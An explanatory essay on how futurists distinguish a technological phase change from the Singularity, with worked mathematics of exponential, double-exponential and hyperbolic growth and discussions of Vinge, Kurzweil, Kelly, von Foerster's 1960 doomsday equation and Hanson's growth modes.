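# Technological phase change and the Singularity: how futurists tell them apart, and whether either is unfathomable

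## What futurists mean by a phase change and by the Singularity

The technological singularity, or Singularity, is a hypothetical event in which technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, and those minds then replace people as the drivers of further progress. A phase change is a broader idea. It is a fast switch of a whole society from one form of organisation, or one rate of growth, to another, as when farming replaced foraging. Futurists, who include writers, engineers and economists, try to work out what technology will do in the long run. They use both terms for very large changes, and some use them interchangeably. Many also say that what follows such a change is unfathomable. Whether that is true depends largely on what the words mean, and their meanings have changed since the 1950s.

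### From von Neumann to Vinge

Accounts of the Singularity usually start with an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam, a friend of von Neumann's for 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives this only one sentence, with no date and no quotation marks. Later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, as does Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter from a futurist book, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation between the two men.

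Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a mathematical term. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value without settling towards any of them or towards infinity. Ulam does not indicate whether he had this in mind. If he did, he was picturing a future with no trend to extrapolate, rather than one in which progress climbs towards infinity.

The present meaning of "Singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, he dated his first use of the term to a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. People would soon create intelligences greater than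 their own, he wrote, and history would then pass through a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He also described a stone wall, not far ahead, blocking any clear view of the future. Part of his evidence came from science fiction, where a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

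Ten years later he expanded the column into a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four depend on better computer hardware. He extended the hardware trend to predict that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He also returned to the image of a wall, now "an opaque wall across the future", and said science-fiction writers were the first to feel it. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future.

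Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress carried very far, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of new technology that they never properly absorbed. He credited the statistician I. J. Good with describing the mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines.

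Vinge also put the idea much more mildly. In a mailing-list debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker claim than saying that such progress would be impenetrable. His definition also didn't specify a speed. He allowed for a hard takeoff lasting hours to months, a soft takeoff lasting years to decades, or no Singularity at all. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this came to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That seems a fair comment on how little the definition commits anyone to, though Vinge's second point does add a claim about human understanding that doesn't follow from the size of a change alone.

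Others loosened the term further. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, defined it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted by Transpolitica, as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge had meant an event rather than a period, and had based his definition on a new kind of mind rather than on the pace of change. Singularity University, which has run courses since 2008, extends the term to the disruption of a single industry, such as digital photography displacing film. In May 2026, Clark (2026) asked in *Import AI 458* how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity", using lower case and the present tense. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, so this usage is hardly fringe, but something people can live through and write about is not obviously what Vinge had in mind in 1983.

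### What the word meant before futurists borrowed it

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01, and it has no value at x = 0. Some growth formulas behave this way at a particular date, and readers who know the mathematics tend to assume that futurists are predicting an infinite quantity of something.

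Black holes are a different analogy. When a large enough star collapses, its gravity becomes so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape from within a boundary called the event horizon. The singularity is at the centre, where, in the words of Stephen Hawking that the Long Now Foundation quotes, "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Futurists often conflate the horizon with the singularity. The horizon hides things from observers who stay outside, but according to general relativity, a traveller who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing special at the crossing. If the Singularity is like a horizon, people may be unable to see past it from here and still understand their surroundings perfectly well when they get there.

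A third meaning is a point where a simple model fails, as at the centre of the black hole. The equations of general relativity give an infinite density there, which most physicists take as a sign that the equations no longer apply. Steam is a more everyday example. A simple formula relates its pressure, volume and temperature quite well until it condenses, but the water needs a different formula.

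In a 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge said he wanted "Singularity" to convey, among other things, a "wall" or "prediction horizon" and a point where a smooth, simple description fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He denied more than once that anything becomes infinite. He called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of his term, and said he liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, apart from its religious overtones. A proof that no real quantity can become infinite therefore does not affect his claim.

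### Freezing water

"Phase change" also comes from physics. As a glass of water cools from 10 °C, its density shifts slightly but it stays liquid. At 0 °C the temperature stops falling, and the molecules, which had been sliding past one another, lock into a regular lattice that takes up about 9 per cent more room. Cooling a gram of liquid water by one degree means removing about 4.2 joules of heat, while freezing it at 0 °C means removing about 334. Futurists use the analogy because a gradual change in the cause produces an abrupt change in structure. Someone who had only seen liquid water would be unlikely to guess that ice could exist, but the change is not mysterious to anyone who has watched water freeze.

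It may look as though a phase change is the sober alternative to a singularity. Physics does not oppose the two words in that way. Physicists describe freezing with a quantity called the free energy, G = H − TS, where H is the heat content of the substance (its enthalpy), T the absolute temperature and S the entropy, a measure of molecular disorder. At a given temperature and pressure, a substance settles into whichever form has the lower G. Liquid water has one smooth curve of G against temperature and ice has another, and the curves cross at 0 °C. Follow the lower of the two through the crossing and there is a kink. The slope of each curve is −S, so the size of the kink is the jump in entropy, 334 joules divided by 273 kelvin, or about 1.2 joules per gram per kelvin. At the kink the function has no single slope, and no one smooth formula covers both sides. That makes it a singular point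 in the mathematical sense, although G itself stays finite throughout. (The kink is perfectly sharp only for an idealised, infinitely large body of water; in a real glass the rounding is far too small to measure.)

A phase transition is therefore a singularity of the kind where a simple model fails. The physicist Didier Sornette and a co-author applied this idea to social change in a paper on growth formulas that reach infinity at a fixed date. Sandberg (2009), *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes their statement that singularities are "always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena". The infinity never arrives, but it marks an abrupt change of regime like the ones in phase transitions. On this view, the infinite value is a crude sign that such a change is coming, and it gives little information about what the world will be like afterwards.

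### The two terms side by side

Futurists have linked the two terms since at least 1998, though not always in the same way. In that year's debate, the novelist David Brin listed three possible outcomes for civilisation: self-destruction, a retreat into some more traditional kind of society, or a singularity of some kind, "or at least a phase shift", which would lift society to a higher level and leave it knowing more. The "at least" makes the phase shift the weaker claim. Vinge replied that the Singularity was his own version of the third outcome, and that unfortunately it did not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity. Brin later dropped the qualification. In an essay first published in 2004 and quoted by Transpolitica, he equated a "positive singularity" with a phase shift to a higher society.

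For the Australian writer Damien Broderick, the phase change was, if anything, the stronger idea. Broderick (2012) wondered whether the third millennium would bring a "phase change into some altogether unprecedented state of being". He pictured progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the previous one flattens. The curves steepen until forecasters have no pattern left to map, a condition he called opacity. His phase change therefore includes everything Vinge meant by a wall.

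More recently, the term has been used to answer an objection to the Singularity. The philosopher Max More published "The Non-Singular Singularity" in *Extropic Thoughts* on 24 August 2025. A reader objected that technological change did not seem to be accelerating, since productivity in the United States grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent over the next 35 years. The person replying, apparently More himself, conceded that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential, but said that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, "singularity as phase change rather than as an ...". This answers the objection, because slow growth before a break is no evidence against the break. But anyone who argues this way can no longer cite the growth record as evidence for a Singularity, and needs some other reason to expect one.

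A similar exchange took place in early 2026 under an essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who holds that a singularity always looks near on an exponential curve. A reader replied that phase transitions are a matter of "symmetry breaking", not rate. In physics, water breaks symmetry when it freezes, because the liquid is the same in every direction while an ice crystal has preferred directions. The reader suggested that the social counterpart is a moment when the rules by which people coordinate change abruptly although the underlying variable moves smoothly. The answer, evidently from Kelly, was that he had conflated the two ideas, and that a phase transition could come any day, long before the Singularity. Sandberg gives a toy model that supports the distinction, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a low start,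 eventually overtaking it without any acceleration.

"Phase change" seems best used for the form of a transition, whatever its cause. "The Singularity", in Vinge's sense, also specifies a cause, minds greater than ours, and a consequence, that people understand less of what follows. The industrial revolution can then count as a phase change without being a Singularity. Whether every Singularity would be a phase change is less clear, because a soft takeoff might be too gradual to feel like a switch. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge described the gentlest scenario he knew of, in which humanity and its machines grow together into a single large organism. A listener at a 1982 AI conference had told Vinge that he thought this had already happened centuries ago.

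### Attempts to sort the meanings

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the Singularity into three claims, which he called Verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates superhuman intelligence) and Unpredictability (nobody can know much about what comes afterwards). Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, people should say that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about it. He thought this question was only about wording, but he regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so discouraged them from thinking further.

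Anders Sandberg's early list, as Broderick reported it in the same debate, was different. In the Transcension, humans change into something more than human and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress is fastest, just before it begins to slow. The Wall is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. By 2009 Sandberg had counted nine meanings in the literature, including "phase transition" and "prediction horizon". He included infinite progress for completeness but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also observed that Vinge's own essay uses several of the nine.

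The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted arguments instead of definitions. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change: technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
- Event Horizon: minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. In the strong form, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind would take an equally smart one.
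- Intelligence Explosion: smarter minds can build still smarter ones. In the strong form, the loop runs away rapidly until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by making any prediction and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that the old pace holds. Yudkowsky identified the Event Horizon as the original meaning of "Singularity." This matches Vinge's 1983 column, though the strong form goes well beyond the two points Vinge reduced his idea to in 1998.

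### Three senses of "unfathomable"

Unpredictability, the Wall and the Event Horizon all involve a limit on what people can know or understand about the future, but the limit is not always the same. Sandberg's description of the Wall includes two limits, one on the ability to "predict" and one on the ability to "understand".

An event is *unforeseeable* if nobody can predict it, even if it is easy to understand once it has happened. Transpolitica quotes an example from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 of a rock balanced on a mountainside at what he called a "singular point". Nobody can predict which way the rock will roll, but its path is easy to understand afterwards.

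Something is *ungraspable* if people could not understand it even with the thing in front of them and a patient teacher. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, calculus is ungraspable for the dog. Something ungraspable can still be partly predictable. The dog may learn to predict that its owner will leave the house at eight without understanding what a job is.

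An experience is *unimaginable* if someone who has not had it can describe it from the outside but cannot conceive what it is like. For example, a person blind from birth can learn all of optics without knowing what red looks like.

Vinge uses all three senses, usually without saying that the meaning has changed. The novelist who cannot set a story a century ahead has a problem of foresight. The world that passes "far beyond our understanding" in the 1983 column is ungraspable. The 1993 essay raises a problem of imagination when it discusses immortality and a mind that has to keep growing for as long as it lives, until it has perhaps no fellow-feeling left for the person it began as. A reader can follow that description easily and still have almost no idea of what being that mind would be like.

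## Which growth curves have a singular point

Vinge denied that anything would become infinite, but the graph that usually accompanies talk of the Singularity seems to show something doing so. Its line runs almost flat for a long time and then climbs almost straight up. Two different formulas can produce this picture. Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year and is finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, and the formula goes to infinity at a date that can be calculated in advance. That date is a singular point, which an exponential curve doesn't have. Futurists and their critics both confuse the two kinds of growth, and some well-known arguments about whether a singularity is "near" depend on this confusion.

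### No date on an exponential is special

Exponential growth follows the formula x(t) = x₀e^(gt), where x₀ is the size at the start, g the growth rate, t the time in years and e about 2.718. If g is 0.02, the quantity grows by about 2 per cent a year and doubles every 35 years. Now compare the curve with itself s years later:

x(t + s) = x₀e^(g(t + s)) = e^(gs) · x(t)

On an exponential curve with growth rate g, the stretch that starts a time s later is the earlier stretch multiplied by a fixed number, e^(gs). Moving along the curve is therefore equivalent to changing the units, such as from thousands to millions. Without numbers on the axes, nobody could tell an early piece of the curve from a late one.

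The bend that people see comes from the chart's scale. Something that doubles every year reaches 1,024 times its starting size after ten years. On a ten-year chart, the first five years lie in the bottom 3 per cent of the height, and growth seems to take off at about year seven. On a twenty-year chart, the first ten years lie in the bottom thousandth, and growth seems to take off at about year seventeen.

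Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but an exponential has no knee in the mathematical sense. His parable about a lake suggests a better way to put his point. Lily pads on the lake double in number every few days. The owner leaves for a few weeks when they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed his fish. The day the lake fills up is special because of the size of the lake. Similarly, if computing power grows exponentially, it will match that of the human brain on some date, which is special because of the brain. A forecaster can get a date from an exponential only by using a threshold that doesn't come from the curve itself.

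### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such growth because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution, with each generation of technology providing more powerful tools for building the next. He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At the 2000 rate, the progress of the whole twentieth century would take about 20 years, and that of the twenty-first would take something like 20,000. (A smooth doubling every decade from 2000 gives about 15,000, which is close enough for a claim of this kind.) It is much less clear how anyone would measure a "year of progress", but even if the measure is sound, the total for the century is finite.

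Kurzweil also says that technologies often show "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the rate starts at g₀ and rises as g₀e^(ht), the size is

x(t) = x₀ · exp[(g₀/h)(e^(ht) − 1)]

This formula has a finite value at every t, however large. Suppose growth starts at 2 per cent a year and the rate doubles every decade. After fifty years the quantity is about 7,700 times its original size. After a hundred it has grown by a factor with 129 digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical quantity could grow that much, so the trend would have to break well before then, but the formula doesn't set a date by which the break must happen.

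Kurzweil wrote that, strictly speaking, the growth rates around his Singularity "will still be finite", but so extreme that the changes will seem to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Whether change will seem like a rupture depends on how fast people can absorb it. Kurzweil may be right, but his claim needs evidence about people, which a growth curve doesn't provide.

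### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

For a curve with a real singular point, suppose that the growth rate is proportional to the size reached: 2 per cent a year at size 1, 4 per cent at size 2, 20 per cent at size 10. The yearly increase is then the rate, kx, multiplied by the size, x:

dx/dt = kx²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow the reciprocal, 1/x. Its rate of change is −(1/x²) · dx/dt, which equals −k, so 1/x falls by the same amount every year. A line that falls steadily must reach zero, and it does so at T = 1/(kx₀). When 1/x is zero, x is infinite. Written in terms of that date, the solution is

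x(t) = 1/(k(T − t))

With k = 0.02 and a starting size of 1, T is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. These times add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 50.

The table compares this with the two curves that never reach infinity. All three start at size 1 with growth of 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential, steady 2% | Double exponential, rate doubles every decade | Hyperbolic, rate proportional to size |
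|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 76 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 4,100 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 7,700 | no value |
| 60 | 3.3 | 78 million | −5 |

The double exponential is ahead of the hyperbola until the last two and a half days of the fifty years. So whether a curve has a singular point depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself, not on how fast it is along the way. In the double exponential, each doubling in size adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate, which is too weak a feedback to make the size infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate rises as any positive power of the size, however small, the size does become infinite at a finite date, though it may be far off. With the rate rising as the tenth root of size, that date comes after 500 years instead of 50.

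In the last row of the table, the hyperbolic formula gives a size of minus five for a time after the date of its singular point. A population of minus five million would be a sign that the formula had stopped applying, not that society had entered a mysterious new state.

The choice of curve matters most when there are few measurements. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticized forecasts for devices that link a brain to a computer. People could send 2 bits a minute through them in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later, and enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Any of these curves can fit two measurements. A straight line through them gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential gives about 1.4 million. A hyperbola reaches infinity less than three months after the second measurement. Nordmann's own objection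 was that sending each bit takes great concentration, and that fitting a curve to past speeds leaves this out. He called this kind of reasoning "simple-minded extrapolation". That seems fair for this example, but Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, rests on far more than two measurements.

### Kelly's singularity that is always near

The best-known criticism of these curves is Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he published on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and reposted in early 2026. It begins with Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, with each step multiplying the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that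 slopes down towards the present.

The chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly wrote about it. Kevin Drum, a blogger at the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to his own day, and the singularity then seemed to be happening at that moment. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found a singularity in 1800. A similar effect appears on ordinary axes. Philip Winston drew an exponential that looked vertical thirty years ahead, then extended it by another ten years. The part that had looked vertical now looked flat, and the curve looked steep near its new end instead. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer, and in 2026 he still called it "an ongoing illusion".

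Winston's drawings correctly show the rescaling property of the exponential, and they are a good answer to the claim that something must happen at the steep end of such a curve.

But Kelly describes the chart incorrectly when he says that an exponential becomes a straight line on a log-log graph. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + gt, which is a straight line only on a semi-log graph, where time stays on an ordinary axis. On Kurzweil's chart both axes are logarithmic and time runs backwards from an end date T, so a straight line of this slope means that the rate of events follows the hyperbolic formula C/(T − t), where C is a constant. Taken literally, the chart shows the one kind of growth for which some dates really are special.

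But T in the chart is the day the artist counted back from, and nobody estimated it from the events. Suppose the events had followed a hyperbola that ends in 2026. Franklin, counting back from 1800, would not have seen a straight line. The gaps between events would have shrunk in proportion to the time left until 2026, so around his own day they would have been roughly constant, at a length proportional to the 226 years left, and his points would have levelled off. They would also have levelled off if the rate of events had been rising exponentially. If Franklin's chart would really have looked like Kurzweil's, as Kelly supposes, then neither curve produced the straight line.

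The pattern most likely comes from the choice of events. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate of one a year, but an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The gaps between listed events would then grow in proportion to how long ago they happened. Plotted on Kurzweil's axes, the events would scatter around a straight line ending on the day the list was made, even if history had not accelerated. His chart seems open to this problem, because it counts a whole class of animals as one event at its far end and the personal computer as one event at its near end. Change may still have accelerated, but a list of milestones is poor evidence of it, and it would be better to count something that doesn't depend on what people remember.

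The reader who raised broken symmetry with Kelly in 2026 agreed that no point on a smooth exponential is special "as a rate". Kelly conceded that an old-fashioned singularity "was not about exponentials" and should be kept apart from the intelligence explosion. That seems right. His essay counts against a singularity inferred from the shape of an exponential, but not against Vinge's, which never depended on the shape of a curve.

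### More people, more ideas

People are easier to count than milestones, and for several centuries the world's population grew roughly hyperbolically. Bacteria with unlimited food grow exponentially, because each one divides at the same rate however many others there are. Among people, though, one person's invention can help everyone else. The economist Michael Kremer built the best-known model of this in 1993.

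The argument has two parts. First, each person has about the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and an idea can spread to everybody without being used up, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Second, for most of history, better technology meant more food, which led to more surviving children rather than richer adults, so population rose in step with technology. Together, these make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to its size, so doubling the population doubles that rate, and the equation is again dx/dt = kx².

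Kremer found some support in regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, these regions ranked in the same order by technology as by population, with the joined landmass of Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is suggestive, but there were only four regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farm.

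The loop breaks once better technology makes families richer and they respond by having fewer children, because extra ideas then no longer produce extra people. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) dates the break to the 1960s and speculates that AI could repair the loop by turning money into researchers without population growth.

### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, worked out where such a loop would lead more than thirty years before Kremer. On 4 November 1960 he, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot suggested that people, because they can communicate, might instead form ever larger coalitions,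 until humanity was in effect a single player in a game against nature. Growth per person would then rise as the population grew.

They fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The fit gave an exponent so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The population estimates deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent on average. By the authors' calculation, Charlemagne could have used the population figures available in his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

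The exact day was partly a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) reproduces part of a news story in *Science*, which says that von Foerster looked for a suitable date near the middle of his range and found a Friday the 13th. It was also his birthday. The range was plus or minus five and a half years, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* made clear in 1960. The paper's subtitle said that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years.

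Demographers were not amused. They objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. The doubling time in the formula is about half the time remaining, so it fell below nine months in 2025, and the formula had become biologically impossible more than a year before its infinity. Harold Dorn, a public health expert, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". In this he was wrong, as the figures show (in billions, for the start of each year):

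| Year | Formula | Real population, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The real population fell behind the formula in the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, puts the change at around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994. The formula and the estimates were so close in those years that either account could be right.

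The growth rate broke from the formula in the 1960s, but the formula still predicted the total population well thirty years later. Medicine, sanitation and better food production had cut death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high, so real growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s, when the formula implied only about 1.5. Real growth then slowed while the formula's rate kept rising. By 2000 the formula implied 3.7 per cent a year, and the actual rate was about 1.3. The earlier fast growth kept the population above the curve for much of this time, so the totals alone didn't show that it had stopped growing hyperbolically soon after the paper came out.

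The slowdown came from smaller families. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) lists city life and wider access to education among the causes. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed reducing family size deliberately, using a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, though no world authority set it at that level. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer, but von Foerster's group was closer to the truth about how growth might slow than about when it would become infinite.

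Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Viennese palace, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* that October, called the equation a warning against extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, said its purpose was to show how hopeless it is to apply a fixed model to a society that can react and regulate itself. If so, the paper makes much the same point as Birchenall's warning.

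Even if the infinity came in the spring of 2032, the end of the formula's margin of error, the formula would put about 33 billion people on Earth now, four times the real number. The date is also less certain than that margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the formula, reports a "reasonably nice fit" with a doomsday around 2100. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with an infinity in 2030.

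Someone in 1960 could properly have concluded from the formula that a fundamental change "of some kind, must be coming", as Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) puts it. The trend had to break by the date at which the formula reached infinity, and it broke some sixty years before then. The formula could not show whether famine, war or smaller families would break the trend, so to that extent the change was unforeseeable from the curve alone. But the change was that parents had fewer children, which people living through it could understand without any new mathematics.

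## Phase change as a switch from one growth rate to another

World population fell below von Foerster's hyperbola because families had fewer children as they grew richer. Those families also produced more, so total output followed a different path from population, at least over the last century. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised through 2000) describes two million years of output as three long periods of exponential growth, with phase changes as the switches between them. Each period had its own steady doubling time, and each after the first grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

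### Three growth modes in two million years

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson's series relies on population estimates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and the economic historian Brad De Long used a simple relation between how fast a population grew and how much each person produced to estimate output from population. Hanson kept De Long's figures back to 10,000 BC. For earlier times he used two newer population estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. The series has 54 points, and its unit is the number of people that the world's output could have supported at subsistence level.

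Hanson first tried adding exponentials together:

world product = A₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

Each D is a doubling time, and each A sets the size of one term. A term with a short doubling time can be too small to notice for hundreds of thousands of years and then suddenly overtake the others. The four-term fit had an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best single hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004.

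One of the four terms was awkward. It doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, but it didn't correspond to any recognisable kind of economy. Hanson concluded that it was there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt. He replaced the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

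Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharply one takes over from the other. When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is large, C is close to whichever is bigger, so the switch is almost instant. When a is close to zero, each mode raises the value of the other and the switch is slow. Hanson's fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It gave a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Industry supplied farms with better technology, and better farming released workers for industry.

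| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Doublings of output | Doubling time, CES fit | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
| (unnamed) | 58 years | 3.2 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | more than 6.3 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Hanson preferred the CES fit, although its average error of 1.7 per cent is only slightly better. Oddly, industry begins to dominate only in 2020 in this fit, so much of the modern economy outside agriculture must still belong to the "old" mode. Hanson tentatively suggested that the new mode might be science, meaning the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

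The switches were short compared with the doubling times before them. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson wrote that the farming transition took a few millennia, while the forager doubling time before it was about a quarter of a million years. The industrial transition took a few centuries, while the farming doubling time was about 900 years. His later blog post *Testing My Growth Model* gives the farming transition a much longer span, with growth accelerating from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. That span is about four tenths of a forager doubling time, compared with one or two hundredths for a few millennia.

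Hanson used the longer span to test his model against the past. If growth rose gradually over that period, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, although many archaeologists once believed there was one. He cited evidence against such a revolution, including evidence that hunters were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought. This is weak support for growth modes, though, because a gradual archaeological record would fit a single smooth curve at least as well.

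An economy capable of fast growth may take a long time to start because, in Hanson's simplest explanation, a new growth mode needs a minimum scale, such as a certain density of people or level of technology. An innovation may grow much faster than the economy for a while, but it nearly always slows down once the size of the rest of the economy limits it. Very rarely, an innovation reorganises the economy so thoroughly that total growth rises to match its own.

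### What Hanson inferred about a fourth mode

Hanson then asked what another switch would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the CES fit, the doubling time had halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each change of mode, counting the much older growth of animal brains as the mode before foraging. Halving the latest doubling time, 6.3 years, as many times again gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If such a mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson acknowledged that readers might find this too fantastic to take seriously, but argued that a correct forecast of either earlier transition would have seemed just as fantastic.

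The result depends heavily on which of the two fits he used. The four-term sum, which describes the same data almost as well, gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. An economy that doubles every four years would be astonishing, but people could probably still run it with familiar institutions. That seems much less likely if it doubles every two weeks.

The dates are even less certain. If industry had lasted as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode in the CES fit would already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. The growth of brains lasted about 16 doublings, and using that number instead gives 2072. Counting only the growth of the industrial term, rather than of all output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson concluded that a very fast new mode was likely within a century if the pattern holds and no physical limit prevents it.

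In his 2008 article, he estimated a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and predicted that the economy, which then doubled in about 15 years, would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month fits the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never had that doubling time.

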